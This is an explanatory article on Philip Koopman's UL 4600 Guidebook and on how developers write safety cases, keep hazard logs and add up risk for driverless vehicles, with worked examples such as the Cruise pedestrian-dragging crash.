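# Philip Koopman's "The UL 4600 Guidebook" and his advice on writing safety cases for autonomous vehicles

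## The guidebook and the standard it explains

*The UL 4600 Guidebook*, published in November 2022, is a short introduction to UL 4600, the US safety standard for vehicles that drive with no person supervising them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote both the book and the original proposal for the standard. He calls the book "a tour guidebook and not a textbook." It has 138 pages, about 100 of them main text, while the standard has nearly 300.

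He wrote it for two kinds of reader. Engineers can use it to prepare before they open the standard, and people who only want to know what UL 4600 covers can stop at the book. The description of the free *UL 4600 Guidebook Sample* (2022) gives the order of the contents. The early chapters cover the history, the key terms, how a safety case works, and the prompt elements, which are lists of topics that a developer should consider. Then comes a tour of the standard, chapter by chapter. The last chapter has pointers to further material, including how to read the current edition of the standard for free. For the question of how safe a driverless car ought to be before anyone deploys it, Koopman had published a much longer book two months earlier, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

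### What a safety case is

A company that builds a driverless car has to convince other people that the car is safe enough for public roads. It could report that the car passed a fixed list of tests, or it could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard.

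A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that the developer must show to be true, the argument gives the reason for believing it, and the evidence supports the argument. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, a company that Koopman co-founded, turned these into three plain questions: what does safe mean, why do we think it's safe, and where's the data? Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, used pedestrians as the example:

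- Claim: the system avoids pedestrians.
- Argument: it detects them and maneuvers to avoid them.
- Evidence: tests, analysis and simulations.

This claim is too coarse to check, so Koopman splits it into smaller ones: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it maneuvers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't. Each needs its own evidence. The split also makes weak spots easier to find. A car that brakes perfectly for every pedestrian it detects can still hit one it fails to detect, and brake testing won't reveal that failure.

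The *item* is the whole thing under assessment. In the scope text of the standard's third edition, UL (2023) prefers this word to "system" or "product" because a vehicle's safety can depend on infrastructure, services and support processes outside the vehicle. A route planner on a remote server, for example, is part of the item if it helps to control the car.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which the developer designs the vehicle, such as types of road, weather and speeds. A developer may leave a condition out of the ODD, but must then argue that doing so creates no unacceptable risk. UL's example is snow. Because snow can start without warning in the middle of a trip, a developer that excludes it has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane. The developer also has to show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in the city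 where the vehicle operates for the occasional in-lane stop to be an acceptable risk. Similarly, a developer can keep unpaved roads off the map, but it also needs a way to quickly identify a road that has lost its markings during repaving and is still open to traffic.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why this matters more when nobody is driving. In older systems, a human operator enforces the limits, such as a pilot who decides not to fly into extreme weather. A driverless car has no operator, so by default the car itself has to refuse the trip, or respond safely when conditions change at short notice.

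### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

UL 4600 regulates the quality of a company's argument that its autonomous vehicles are safe. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a claim-based safety case, sets criteria for judging it, and requires a hazard log, a maintained record of known hazards. It does not require particular parts, such as a specific sensor, or prescribe an overall design process. Underwriters Laboratories, the non-profit body that issued the standard, announced in 2020 that it sets no pass/fail criteria and does not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk.

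In his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, Koopman explains why the standard can still apply as technology changes. UL 4600 only provides a way to check whether the explanation of safety is credible, whereas a standard that named particular technology might lock in methods that soon go out of date.

A drawback of this freedom is that the developer also decides what "safe" means. Under the standard's definitions, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. Two companies could presumably set different targets and both conform to the standard. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add their own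 topics.

A developer must consider a very wide range of situations. One of UL's examples is a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, the traffic signals have lost power, and injured people at the building exits are calling for driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. The developer has to think about this situation and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle doesn't have to provide full service there. The developer could, for example, keep the vehicle away.

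UL 4600 doesn't cover human driving. If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether the car gives the full ten seconds and whether a defect in the brake controls could stop the driver from regaining control. It doesn't cover whether ten seconds is enough, or whether the driver is qualified and alert. It also excludes road tests of prototypes, to the extent that the developer's argument relies on a human safety driver, as well as the safety of remote driving, legal liability, ethical questions, battery safety and crash protection. For cybersecurity, it has a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles.

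### How it works with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Car makers already use two international safety standards that overlap with UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed component or a software defect that makes the vehicle depart from its design. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave as specified but are still dangerous, because the specification has a gap or the technology has a limit. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it, a kind of crash that can happen without a malfunction.

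Other problems fit neither standard well. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation may stop where it is, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Nobody could definitively tie any of them to an injury, but the delays themselves created risk. UL 4600 covers such cases better because its definitions are broader. Harm in ISO 26262 means only harm to people, while a loss in UL 4600 can also be damage to property or the environment, or injury to an animal. UL 4600 also addresses the risk of the whole item, whereas industry practice under ISO 26262 is to deal with hazards one at a time. Koopman and Widen still think that all three standards only partly address the problems that driverless cars have caused on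 real streets.

A developer that has followed ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 can use that work to support its UL 4600 safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* permits conformance to these standards but doesn't require it, and Koopman's FAQ lists MIL-STD-882, a US military standard, as a common alternative to ISO 26262. Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella, meant to ensure that the other standards together result in a safe vehicle.

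Recent papers divide the work the same way. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262 and "the overarching safety case" to UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines those two standards to fill the gaps that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave for highly automated vehicles. Wagner and Carlan (2024) go further in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, saying that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 appeared. They may well be right, but they work for Edge Case Research, which helped write the standard and sells safety services to developers.

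### From the first draft to the third edition

Work on UL 4600 began in about 2018, and a draft existed by March 2019. *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), from UL Standards & Engagement (the standards body's current name), reported that an advisory panel was forming to revise it. Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) described the approach behind the draft. The panel received a voting version dated December 13, 2019, and the first edition followed on April 1, 2020. The voting version and the first edition are nearly identical, according to the public record of Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), so the free voting version is still a fair guide to the first edition.

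Koopman was involved throughout the development of UL 4600. Underwriters Laboratories partnered with him to drive the drafting, and he was a principal contributor to the text and a voting member of the panel. The other voting members came from developers, suppliers, consumer groups, assessment organizations, universities, and state and federal government. Because Koopman helped write the standard, his guidebook is a good source on what the drafters intended, but it isn't an independent assessment of the standard.

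The second edition of the standard, dated March 15, 2022, was current when the book appeared. Seven task groups had worked on that edition, cleaning up the terminology and the discussion of safety cases and giving the independent assessor a more substantive role. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists new requirements for sensors, object tracking and getting out of the vehicle.

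The book was an edition behind the standard less than four months after it came out. The third edition of UL 4600, of March 17, 2023, added autonomous trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). This was a change of plan, since Fratrik and Nneji had promised a separate UL 4600-2 for heavy trucks in their 2020 slides. No fourth edition appears to have followed. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition, and in August 2026 the catalogue history beside ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) ended with the same edition.

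### The chapters and what they cover

Chapters 4 to 17 of the book have the same numbers as the matching clauses of the standard, so a reader can go straight from a chapter to its clause. The table below gives each chapter's main question for a developer and one example. The chapter 7 example comes from a numbered clause in the second edition, and the chapter 8 example comes from a numbered clause in the voting draft, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes it. The other examples match their chapters by subject and come from UL's scope text, Koopman's writing and talks, and incidents on the road.

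| Chapter | Question for the developer | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Terminology | Do we use the key words as the standard defines them? | "Loss" includes damage to property, as well as injury to people | Koopman and Widen |
| 5. The safety case | Does every claim have an argument and evidence behind it? | If the vehicle needs a structured environment, the safety case must rule out operation anywhere else | UL |
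| 6. Hazards and risks | What could cause a loss, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Overflow parking in a farm field, with cows, hay bales and no lane markings | UL |
| 7. Interaction with people and road users | How could people in and around the vehicle come to harm, or cause it? | Clause 7.3.1.2: an authorized occupant can get out safely on demand | Underwriters Laboratories |
| 8. Autonomy functions and support | Does the vehicle sense, predict and plan well enough? | Clause 8.4.1: claims about perception need false-negative and false-positive rates | *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* |
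| 9. Software and system engineering process | Did we build it with enough discipline? | The rate of quality defects in the design process | Koopman |
| 10. Dependability | What happens when parts fail? | Several sensors fail at the same time | Koopman |
| 11. Data and networking | Can we trust the data and the connections? | A concert overloads the cellular network and strands a group of robotaxis | Koopman and Widen |
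| 12. Verification, validation and test | Do our tests show what we say they show? | A simulation model is imprecise or incomplete | UL |
| 13. Tools, COTS and legacy qualification | Can we rely on tools and parts that we didn't make for this vehicle? | A defect in an engineering tool | UL |
| 14. Lifecycle concerns | Will the vehicle stay safe from design to retirement? | New types of object appear on the road after launch | UL |
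| 15. Maintenance | Does the upkeep that safety depends on really happen? | The rate of defects in maintenance and inspection | Koopman |
| 16. Safety performance indicators | Do measurements show that our claims still hold? | How often the vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian | Koopman |
| 17. Assessment | Who has checked the safety case? | An assessor in the same company, at arm's length from the developers | Koopman's blog |

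The people in chapter 7 include passengers and pedestrians, and UL's scope text also lists cargo handlers, maintainers and inspectors. It covers malicious acts as well as accidents and omissions, so the developer has to consider the risk that someone will damage a sensor on purpose.

The perception example in chapter 8 shows how much the standard leaves to the developer. The developer has to give the rates of false negatives (pedestrians the vehicle misses) and false positives (pedestrians it detects who aren't there), but the standard sets no maximum for either. The 2021 review cites researchers who object that a single rate combines false positives that matter a great deal for safety with others that hardly matter. A phantom pedestrian in front of a car on a highway could cause a sudden stop and a rear-end crash, while one on a distant lawn would probably change nothing. So a developer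 who reports good rates still has to argue that the remaining errors are not the dangerous ones. The review finds that car safety standards in general mostly let manufacturers decide how to test perception.

Parts that fail together are the difficult case for dependability. Suppose each of two sensors misses a pedestrian once in a thousand times. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million times. But if low sun blinds both, the figure could be close to once in a thousand, and the second sensor adds very little. Koopman's list of things to measure therefore includes correlated failures across sensors as well as each sensor's failure rate.

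Developers use recorded data both to train the vehicle and to test it. UL's scope text covers inaccurate, incomplete or biased data in training, testing and reports from the field. If a company's recordings contain few wheelchair users, the vehicle may learn to detect them poorly, and tests based on the same recordings are unlikely to expose the problem.

Chapter 13 covers software tools, commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts and legacy components from earlier products. The Robot Report's 2020 list of the standard's lifecycle topics includes the handoff to manufacturing, the supply chain and disposal. A vehicle with a safe design can become unsafe at any of these points, for instance if a supplier changes a part.

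UL 4600 assumes that nobody is driving, but it also addresses the people who maintain the vehicle. If the safety case depends on someone inspecting the vehicle, the developer has to identify that dependence. The standard doesn't cover how to make sure that the inspector is competent and does the job properly. The developer can take credit for a training certificate only to the degree that it provides objective evidence of what the holder can do.

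## Writing the argument and answering the prompts

To write a UL 4600 safety case, a developer states one top-level claim about the vehicle, decides what "acceptable" means for it, and divides the claim until evidence can support each part. The developer then checks the whole argument against the prompt elements. In practice, the developer goes back and forth between these steps, because a prompt often reveals a claim nobody had thought of.

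### The top claim and what "acceptable" means

Uber ATG, formerly Uber's self-driving division, claimed that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads," as its head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Mobility Engineering. Wagner and Carlan claim instead that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in a particular ODD. Naming the ODD makes the claim easier to check. A car safe on dry suburban streets may be dangerous on an icy highway, and "public roads" includes both unless the rest of the safety case narrows the term.

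The developer then has to say how safe is safe enough. UL 4600 leaves that target to the safety case because UL treats the level of risk that society should accept as a legal, policy and ethical question. A panel of engineers and company representatives has no obvious authority to decide how many road deaths a city should tolerate.

The danger is that a company with disappointing test results can lower its target instead of fixing its car. The new argument might be as coherent as the old one.

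Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls "safer than a human driver" just a starting point, because the developer still has to say which driver, when and where. Total deaths can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 80, 40 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would double. Koopman and Widen therefore want an acceptably safe vehicle to have lower risk than human drivers in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently. It should also conform to industry safety standards, meet regulators' requirements and address ethical concerns.

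Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, builds this into a new definition, under which a system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all of its safety constraints. A vehicle with a pattern of dangerous behavior that would justify a recall would then be unacceptable, even if its total risk was low. UL 4600 does not require this definition, but a developer can adopt it today by writing several limits into its safety case instead of one. The developer would still choose many of the limits itself.

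### Dividing the claim

Beuse and Lieu (2023) describe in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* how Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and cars, divides its top claim into subclaims until it reaches evidence. They warn that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia." Test results don't show that a car is safe until someone explains what each result is supposed to prove.

One of Aurora's main claims is that the vehicle is acceptably safe when something fails. A developer could divide this claim by type of failure, then divide the claim about a tire blowout into three: the vehicle notices the blowout, stays in its lane while slowing down, and stops somewhere acceptable. Track tests can directly support the claim about staying in the lane, so the developer can stop dividing there. "The vehicle handles blowouts well" would be too vague, because it's unclear which test result would disprove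 it.

Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language with separate symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence. The diagram makes gaps such as unsupported claims easier to see, but it doesn't strengthen a weak argument.

Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose a developer argues that its car can stop in time because it did so in every braking test. The argument may be valid, but if the test cars all had new tires and the fleet's tires are worn, it isn't sound. UL 4600's definition of a safety case requires a valid case, while Koopman's 2025 definition requires a sound argument. His version seems better for a driverless car, since roads and traffic can change after the developer finishes testing.

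Beuse and Lieu sort Aurora's claims into those about the product, the development process and operation on the road. Product evidence needs more frequent updates than process evidence because it changes as the engineers improve the system. Beuse and Lieu also recommend one owner for each claim, who makes sure that the evidence gets finished. This is difficult when a claim depends on hardware, software and product teams that report to different managers.

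### The prompt elements and their grades

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompt elements. The standard grades each element as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. For example, adding up the risk of the whole item is highly recommended.

An element's grade determines how freely developers may depart from it. Roughly, they must follow a mandatory element, and may set aside a required one only if it can't apply to their vehicle. They may depart more freely from a highly recommended element, but should still record why. A recommended element is a suggestion, which they can decline without a formal justification. Developers should check the exact conditions in the edition of the standard they use.

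UL expects the developer to read and consider every prompt element, whatever its grade.

### One prompt, two answers

Mobility Engineering's examples from the standard include detecting black tire treads, which trucks sometimes shed, on a freshly paved black road. A box-ticking answer might be, "Addressed. The vehicle detects road debris; see the perception test report." That could be true but give very little information, since the debris in the tests may have been cardboard boxes on gray concrete.

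An adequate answer for a robotaxi that drives at 65 miles per hour might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: the vehicle detects a strip of tread on fresh asphalt early enough to stop.
- Argument: with half a second to react and firm braking, the vehicle needs about 100 meters to stop from 65 mph, so it has to detect the tread at least that far away. The cameras may miss it because of the low contrast, but the lidar (a laser sensor) can pick out its shape.
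- Evidence: tests with real strips of tread on new asphalt, by day, at night and in rain. For each condition, the developer reports the detection distance, how often the vehicle misses the tread, and how often it brakes for a harmless patch of tar.

Suppose the tests show that detection is reliable only up to 60 meters. The claim is then false, and the developer has to make a decision that the box-ticking answer would never have prompted. It could limit the vehicle to about 50 mph on fresh asphalt, because the vehicle can stop within 60 meters from that speed. It could keep the vehicle off newly paved roads, but would then have to argue that it learns about repaving quickly enough. Or it could try to show that driving over the tread is an acceptable risk, including for a motorcyclist behind who might be hit by the debris.

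A good overall detection rate wouldn't have revealed the problem either. If tread on fresh asphalt makes up one in 10,000 objects in the test data, missing every strip adds only 0.01 percentage points to the vehicle's overall miss rate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that the voting draft lets developers add "other relevant metrics" to the required false-negative and false-positive rates, and this example shows why they should.

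For a campus shuttle that never exceeds 15 mph, the same prompt takes much less work to answer. Under the same assumptions about braking, the shuttle can stop in about 8 meters, so a short calculation and a few tests at close range may be enough.

### Checkbox compliance

Koopman gives a similar answer to people who complain that the standard is too thick. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," he told Mobility Engineering, and the long lists are there so that a developer doesn't miss any of it. His *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* also says that a developer may leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle.

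This answers the complaint about length well, but it depends on honest judgment about what matters. A team that is behind schedule has an incentive to dismiss a difficult prompt as irrelevant, or to call a hazard unrealistic without looking at data. A written reason at least gives an assessor something to challenge. The opposite mistake is to treat the lists as complete, because a developer could answer every prompt well and still miss a hazard specific to its own vehicle.

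Beuse and Lieu argue that a legal requirement would make box-ticking worse, because companies would write safety cases to satisfy the regulator instead of to examine their own work. The concern is reasonable, but Aurora is also one of the companies that such a law would regulate. A mandate also has precedent, since Wagner and Carlan trace safety cases to a 1989 British requirement for chemical sites. Voluntary safety cases can also turn into paperwork, especially if a company wants one mainly to reassure investors or the public.

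### Arguments that fail on their own

A safety case can cover every prompt and still rest on weak arguments. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected mistakes from safety cases they had come across, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. The paper draws on their experience rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is, but its reasoning is easy to check.

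**Conformance to a standard that assumes a driver.** ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how well a driver could control the vehicle after a malfunction. If a driver could probably cope, the part can be developed less rigorously. Kane and colleagues list ways drivers cope, such as pressing harder on the brake pedal when power assist fails, or steering after a tire blowout. In a driverless car, the automation has to do all of this. A company that adds self-driving equipment to someone else's vehicle may not know which driver abilities the original analysis assumed. Kane and colleagues advise such a company to analyze the vehicle's possible malfunctions itself, and to treat defects reported in comparable production cars as realistic possibilities.

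In a **"proven in use"** argument, a developer claims that a part is safe because it has worked well for a long time. The argument fails if the new use differs from the old one. Ariane 5's engineers reused a navigation system from Ariane 4, and it contributed to the loss of the rocket's first flight. The old record may also be misleading, because people often don't report a malfunction when a backup catches it. A part can therefore look reliable only because of the backup, and a developer that removes the backup because of that record may have a serious accident. The same concern applies to a robotaxi company that wants to remove its safety drivers after a long period without crashes.

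**Road miles.** In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) say that ten million test miles without a serious incident are about a hundred times too few to prove that a vehicle is as safe as a typical human driver. This implies that the proof would take about a billion miles.

The arithmetic supports the general size of their figure, at least for deaths. US traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have about a 90% chance of driving ten million miles without a death. A car ten times as deadly would average one death over that distance but still have a 37% chance of none. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is no worse than one death per 100 million miles. Human drivers would average about ten deaths over a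 billion miles, which is enough for a rough comparison even if the test cars also have some deaths. Less severe crashes are much more common, so a developer can compare those sooner, but it must then argue that fewer minor crashes also mean fewer deaths.

In real test programs, developers also keep changing the software. Kane and colleagues argue that miles driven before a safety-relevant change generally shouldn't count, since the change may have introduced a new defect. Fixing each problem as it appears doesn't help much if there are a huge number of rare problems, each of which will probably happen only once during testing. Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at the same time. On Halloween, for instance, every car in a city may encounter pedestrians in unfamiliar costumes.

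A simulator can run billions of miles cheaply, but someone has to choose the scenarios. If nobody thinks of tire tread on fresh asphalt, even a perfectly accurate simulator won't test for it. According to Kane and colleagues, simulation doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed to discover rare events, although ordinary cars with human drivers can collect much of that data. A developer that keeps rerunning the same scenarios and fixing what fails will eliminate the bugs those scenarios can reveal, but not necessarily others.

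**Tests designed around human perception.** Engineers usually vary the test conditions that seem important to a person, such as a pedestrian's size, clothing or the weather. A machine-learning system may rely on something else. In one hypothetical example, the training data contain an accidental link between shirt color and stepping into the street, so the system uses shirt color to predict what pedestrians will do. A test plan that doesn't vary shirt color would miss this. A car can also pass a test by luck, for example if its planner happens to choose a path that avoids a pedestrian the car never detected.

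All five kinds of evidence are still useful in combination. UL says the safety case must argue for a robust mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and safe road testing, both for the first vehicle and for each software update. Koopman and Wagner also want a developer to show that the vehicle is as safe as anyone can measure before launch, that the engineering was rigorous, that the company learns from experience on the road, and that it has an open safety culture. They accept that nobody will know the true fatality rate on launch day. The public therefore has to trust the developer to some extent, and the safety case has to justify that trust.

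### How developers have structured their cases

Uber ATG was the first organization to use a safety case for self-driving cars, according to Wagner and Carlan. It published its *Safety Case Framework* in July 2019, 16 months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and let others reuse it under a Creative Commons license. A team at Edge Case Research reviewed the framework before publication. Such a framework sets out the claims a developer needs to support, but not the evidence that a particular car meets them, so it helped other companies plan but couldn't show outsiders that Uber's cars were safe.

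Aurora bought Uber ATG in 2021 and adopted the framework. It has five main claims, which Beuse and Lieu summarize in one or two words each:

- Proficient: the vehicle is safe in normal driving.
- Fail-safe: it is safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company finds and resolves problems that could affect safety.
- Resilient: the vehicle is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
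- Trustworthy: the public can have confidence in the company as well as the vehicle.

Aurora selects from this framework to build a separate safety case for each use. When a human operator is on board, the safety case includes claims about hiring, training and monitoring that operator. For driverless operation, Aurora drops those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a low-risk state after a fault. Aurora had to write the operator claims itself because UL 4600 doesn't cover road testing that depends on a human operator.

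Wagner and Carlan report that Aurora published the first four levels of its argument. Aurora's 2023 paper explains the approach and gives a few example claims, but not the hundreds of pieces of evidence that the company expects to need. One of these claims is that the company continually reviews "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and documents its adherence. Aurora deliberately doesn't name the standards, so that it can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument, but this means an outsider can't tell from the claim which standards the company follows.

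Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework goes into more detail. Its three branches clearly reflect Koopman and Wagner's approach. In "Live It Right," the company argues that it has a sound safety culture and safety management. In "Engineer It Right," it argues that it designed and tested the system rigorously against known hazards, and in "Operate It Right," that it deals properly with hazards that appear in operation.

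They published nine levels of the argument, on the principle that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. But they don't intend to publish the templates for the engineering documents that support it, which are probably among the most useful parts for a new developer. The 2024 version doesn't cover cybersecurity, although they plan to add it.

Most of what the public sees is less detailed than any of these frameworks. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that manufacturers often describe their approach to safety in reports. Beuse and Lieu would like such a report to break down the argument and put the evidence in context, so readers don't have to go through thousands of documents. That would make a safety case much easier to follow, but the company would still choose which evidence to include.

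## Keeping the hazard log and adding up the risk

UL 4600 requires developers to keep a hazard log that records the risk, mitigation and current status of each known hazard. The main reason to keep one is that a developer can't argue that it has dealt with a hazard it has forgotten. With a log, a problem one team noticed is not lost when that team moves on to other work.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a method for finding hazards. Fault tree analysis starts from a crash and works backward to its possible causes, while failure mode analysis starts from a part and works forward to what happens if it breaks. Neither is well suited to crashes in which nothing on the car broke, such as the robotaxi hitting the articulated bus. Developers also find hazards in road data, in other companies' crashes and in the prompt elements. If the standard required one technique, every safety case would probably have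 the same blind spots. The drawback of leaving the choice open is that an assessor has to judge whether the list of hazards is good enough, rather than just check that the team followed the steps.

### From identification to closure

A hazard log entry starts with a condition or behavior that could lead to a loss. "Camera failure" is too narrow if the danger is that the vehicle doesn't detect a cyclist, because glare or a badly trained detector could have the same effect.

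The developer then estimates the risk from the probability and severity of the loss. For a rare event, an honest estimate may be a wide range, with a note on where it came from. Next, the developer records the mitigation and the evidence that it works. The entry can be closed when the evidence is in and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has done so. The hazard still exists after the entry is closed, so the entry should list the assumptions that would require reopening it if they changed.

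A software update that affects the mitigation should reopen an entry, and so should a new city, a replacement part, a similar crash at another company or field data that crosses a set threshold. Fleet growth should too, though it is easier to overlook. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another batch of quirks into problems. Suppose something goes wrong once in ten million miles, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of ten cars would encounter it about once in 20 years, and a fleet of 1,000 about five times a year. Never having seen the problem may be a fair reason to give its entry low priority in the smaller fleet, but not in the larger one.

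### The Cruise crash as a log entry

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, drawing on an investigation that Cruise commissioned a law firm to conduct.

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side on a green light. The woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, which sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be clear in time. Oncoming traffic then made her stop in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

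The robotaxi had been tracking both of them, but its software had no way to predict that one would hit the other. The robotaxi lost track of her during the impact, which threw her into its lane. Braking at once would have been just enough to avoid her. The software took about half a second to command hard braking, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car stopped less than two seconds later, then began to pull over 0.05 seconds after that, with her underneath. The software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. The car reached 7.7 mph before slipping wheels triggered another stop. She survived with severe injuries.

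The investigation didn't cover Cruise's backlog of hazards, so Koopman doesn't know whether the company had logged this one. The entry below reconstructs, with hindsight, what the log would have needed to contain before the crash.

| Part of the entry | Reconstructed content |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | After a collision, the vehicle moves while a person is under it or against it |
| Possible causes | Another vehicle knocks a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path; the software loses track of the person or misjudges the type of impact |
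| Severity | Death or severe injury |
| Probability | The rate of collisions with pedestrians, times the share in which the person is trapped and the software doesn't know it; assume a high share until tests show otherwise |
| Mitigation | After any impact that may have involved a person, stay stopped until a human confirms that nobody is trapped |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies that enter from the next lane; error rates for judging impacts; timed drills with the remote staff |
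| Conflict with other entries | A stopped vehicle can block an ambulance or fire engine |
| Closure | A named manager accepts the remaining risk after the tests and drills succeed |
| Reopen after | Any collision with a pedestrian, or any change to tracking, impact detection or the pull-over maneuver |

The first factor in the probability isn't tiny. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers covering its 271.3 million driverless miles would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, or about one every three million miles. A large fleet that drove no better than people would have such crashes regularly, and only some of the victims would need to end up under the car for the risk to matter.

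The mitigation is the hardest part to get right. A mitigation for lost tracking can't depend on the software correctly identifying what the car hit. A weaker entry might have had the car pull over after a side impact and stay put after a frontal one. That rule would have passed every test in which the software classified the impact correctly, but it would have failed on October 2.

Waiting for a human would also have worked only if that human could see the problem. The car automatically sent video to Cruise's remote center in Arizona, but the clips showed the first impact and not the dragging. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time, so live video from it might have been enough to reveal the problem.

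The entry also conflicts with another one. San Francisco had been complaining for months about robotaxis that blocked the street, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over in response. If so, the fix for one hazard made another worse. Engineers are more likely to catch this if the log links the two entries.

### Hazards that seem unrealistic

During the initial analysis, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical." Koopman disagrees, because it's quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into the next lane.

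He had warned against this kind of dismissal four years earlier. Koopman, Kane and Black use the example of lightning in *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019). A team might write that lightning never strikes a moving vehicle, although published data show that it does. The team has to include a strike in its risk analysis, even though the vehicle doesn't have to keep driving normally after one. It might take the team an afternoon to estimate how often strikes happen, find out whether the brakes still work if the main computer fails, and record the answer.

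A developer can still conclude that a hazard is too rare to matter if the developer has a numerical rate to support that. The rate has to be very low if the loss is severe. Most engineers would call a fatal event that happens once in 100 million miles rare, but that event alone would match the death rate of human drivers.

### Adding up the risk

A vehicle's total risk may be unacceptable even if the risk of every entry in the hazard log is acceptable. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends that developers add up the risk of the whole item (prompt element 6.1.1.3.a).

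Suppose a developer sets a limit of ten serious losses per billion kilometers. Its log has thirty hazards, and the developer limits each to one serious loss per billion kilometers. Each hazard uses only a tenth of the total limit, but together they could cause thirty losses, three times the limit. To stay within it, the hazards would have to average no more than a third of a loss each per billion kilometers.

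Adding up the risks also prevents developers from cheating by splitting one hazard into several. Suppose the limit for each hazard is one loss per billion kilometers, and missed pedestrians cause three. A developer could split that hazard into missed pedestrians by day, at dusk and at night, with one loss each, and all three would pass even though the car and the total of three losses haven't changed.

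The sum is valid even if the hazards are not independent, because the average total number of losses is still the sum of the averages for each hazard. But the developer has to count each loss only once, and each estimate has to include shared causes, such as low sun that blinds two sensors at once.

Hazards missing from the log are a bigger problem. Koopman and Widen warn that driverless cars may face a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of hazards, each extremely rare. If 10,000 unlisted hazards each caused one serious loss per trillion kilometers, together they would cause ten per billion kilometers, the developer's entire limit. A careful developer would reserve part of the limit for hazards it hasn't found, though nobody knows how large that part should be.

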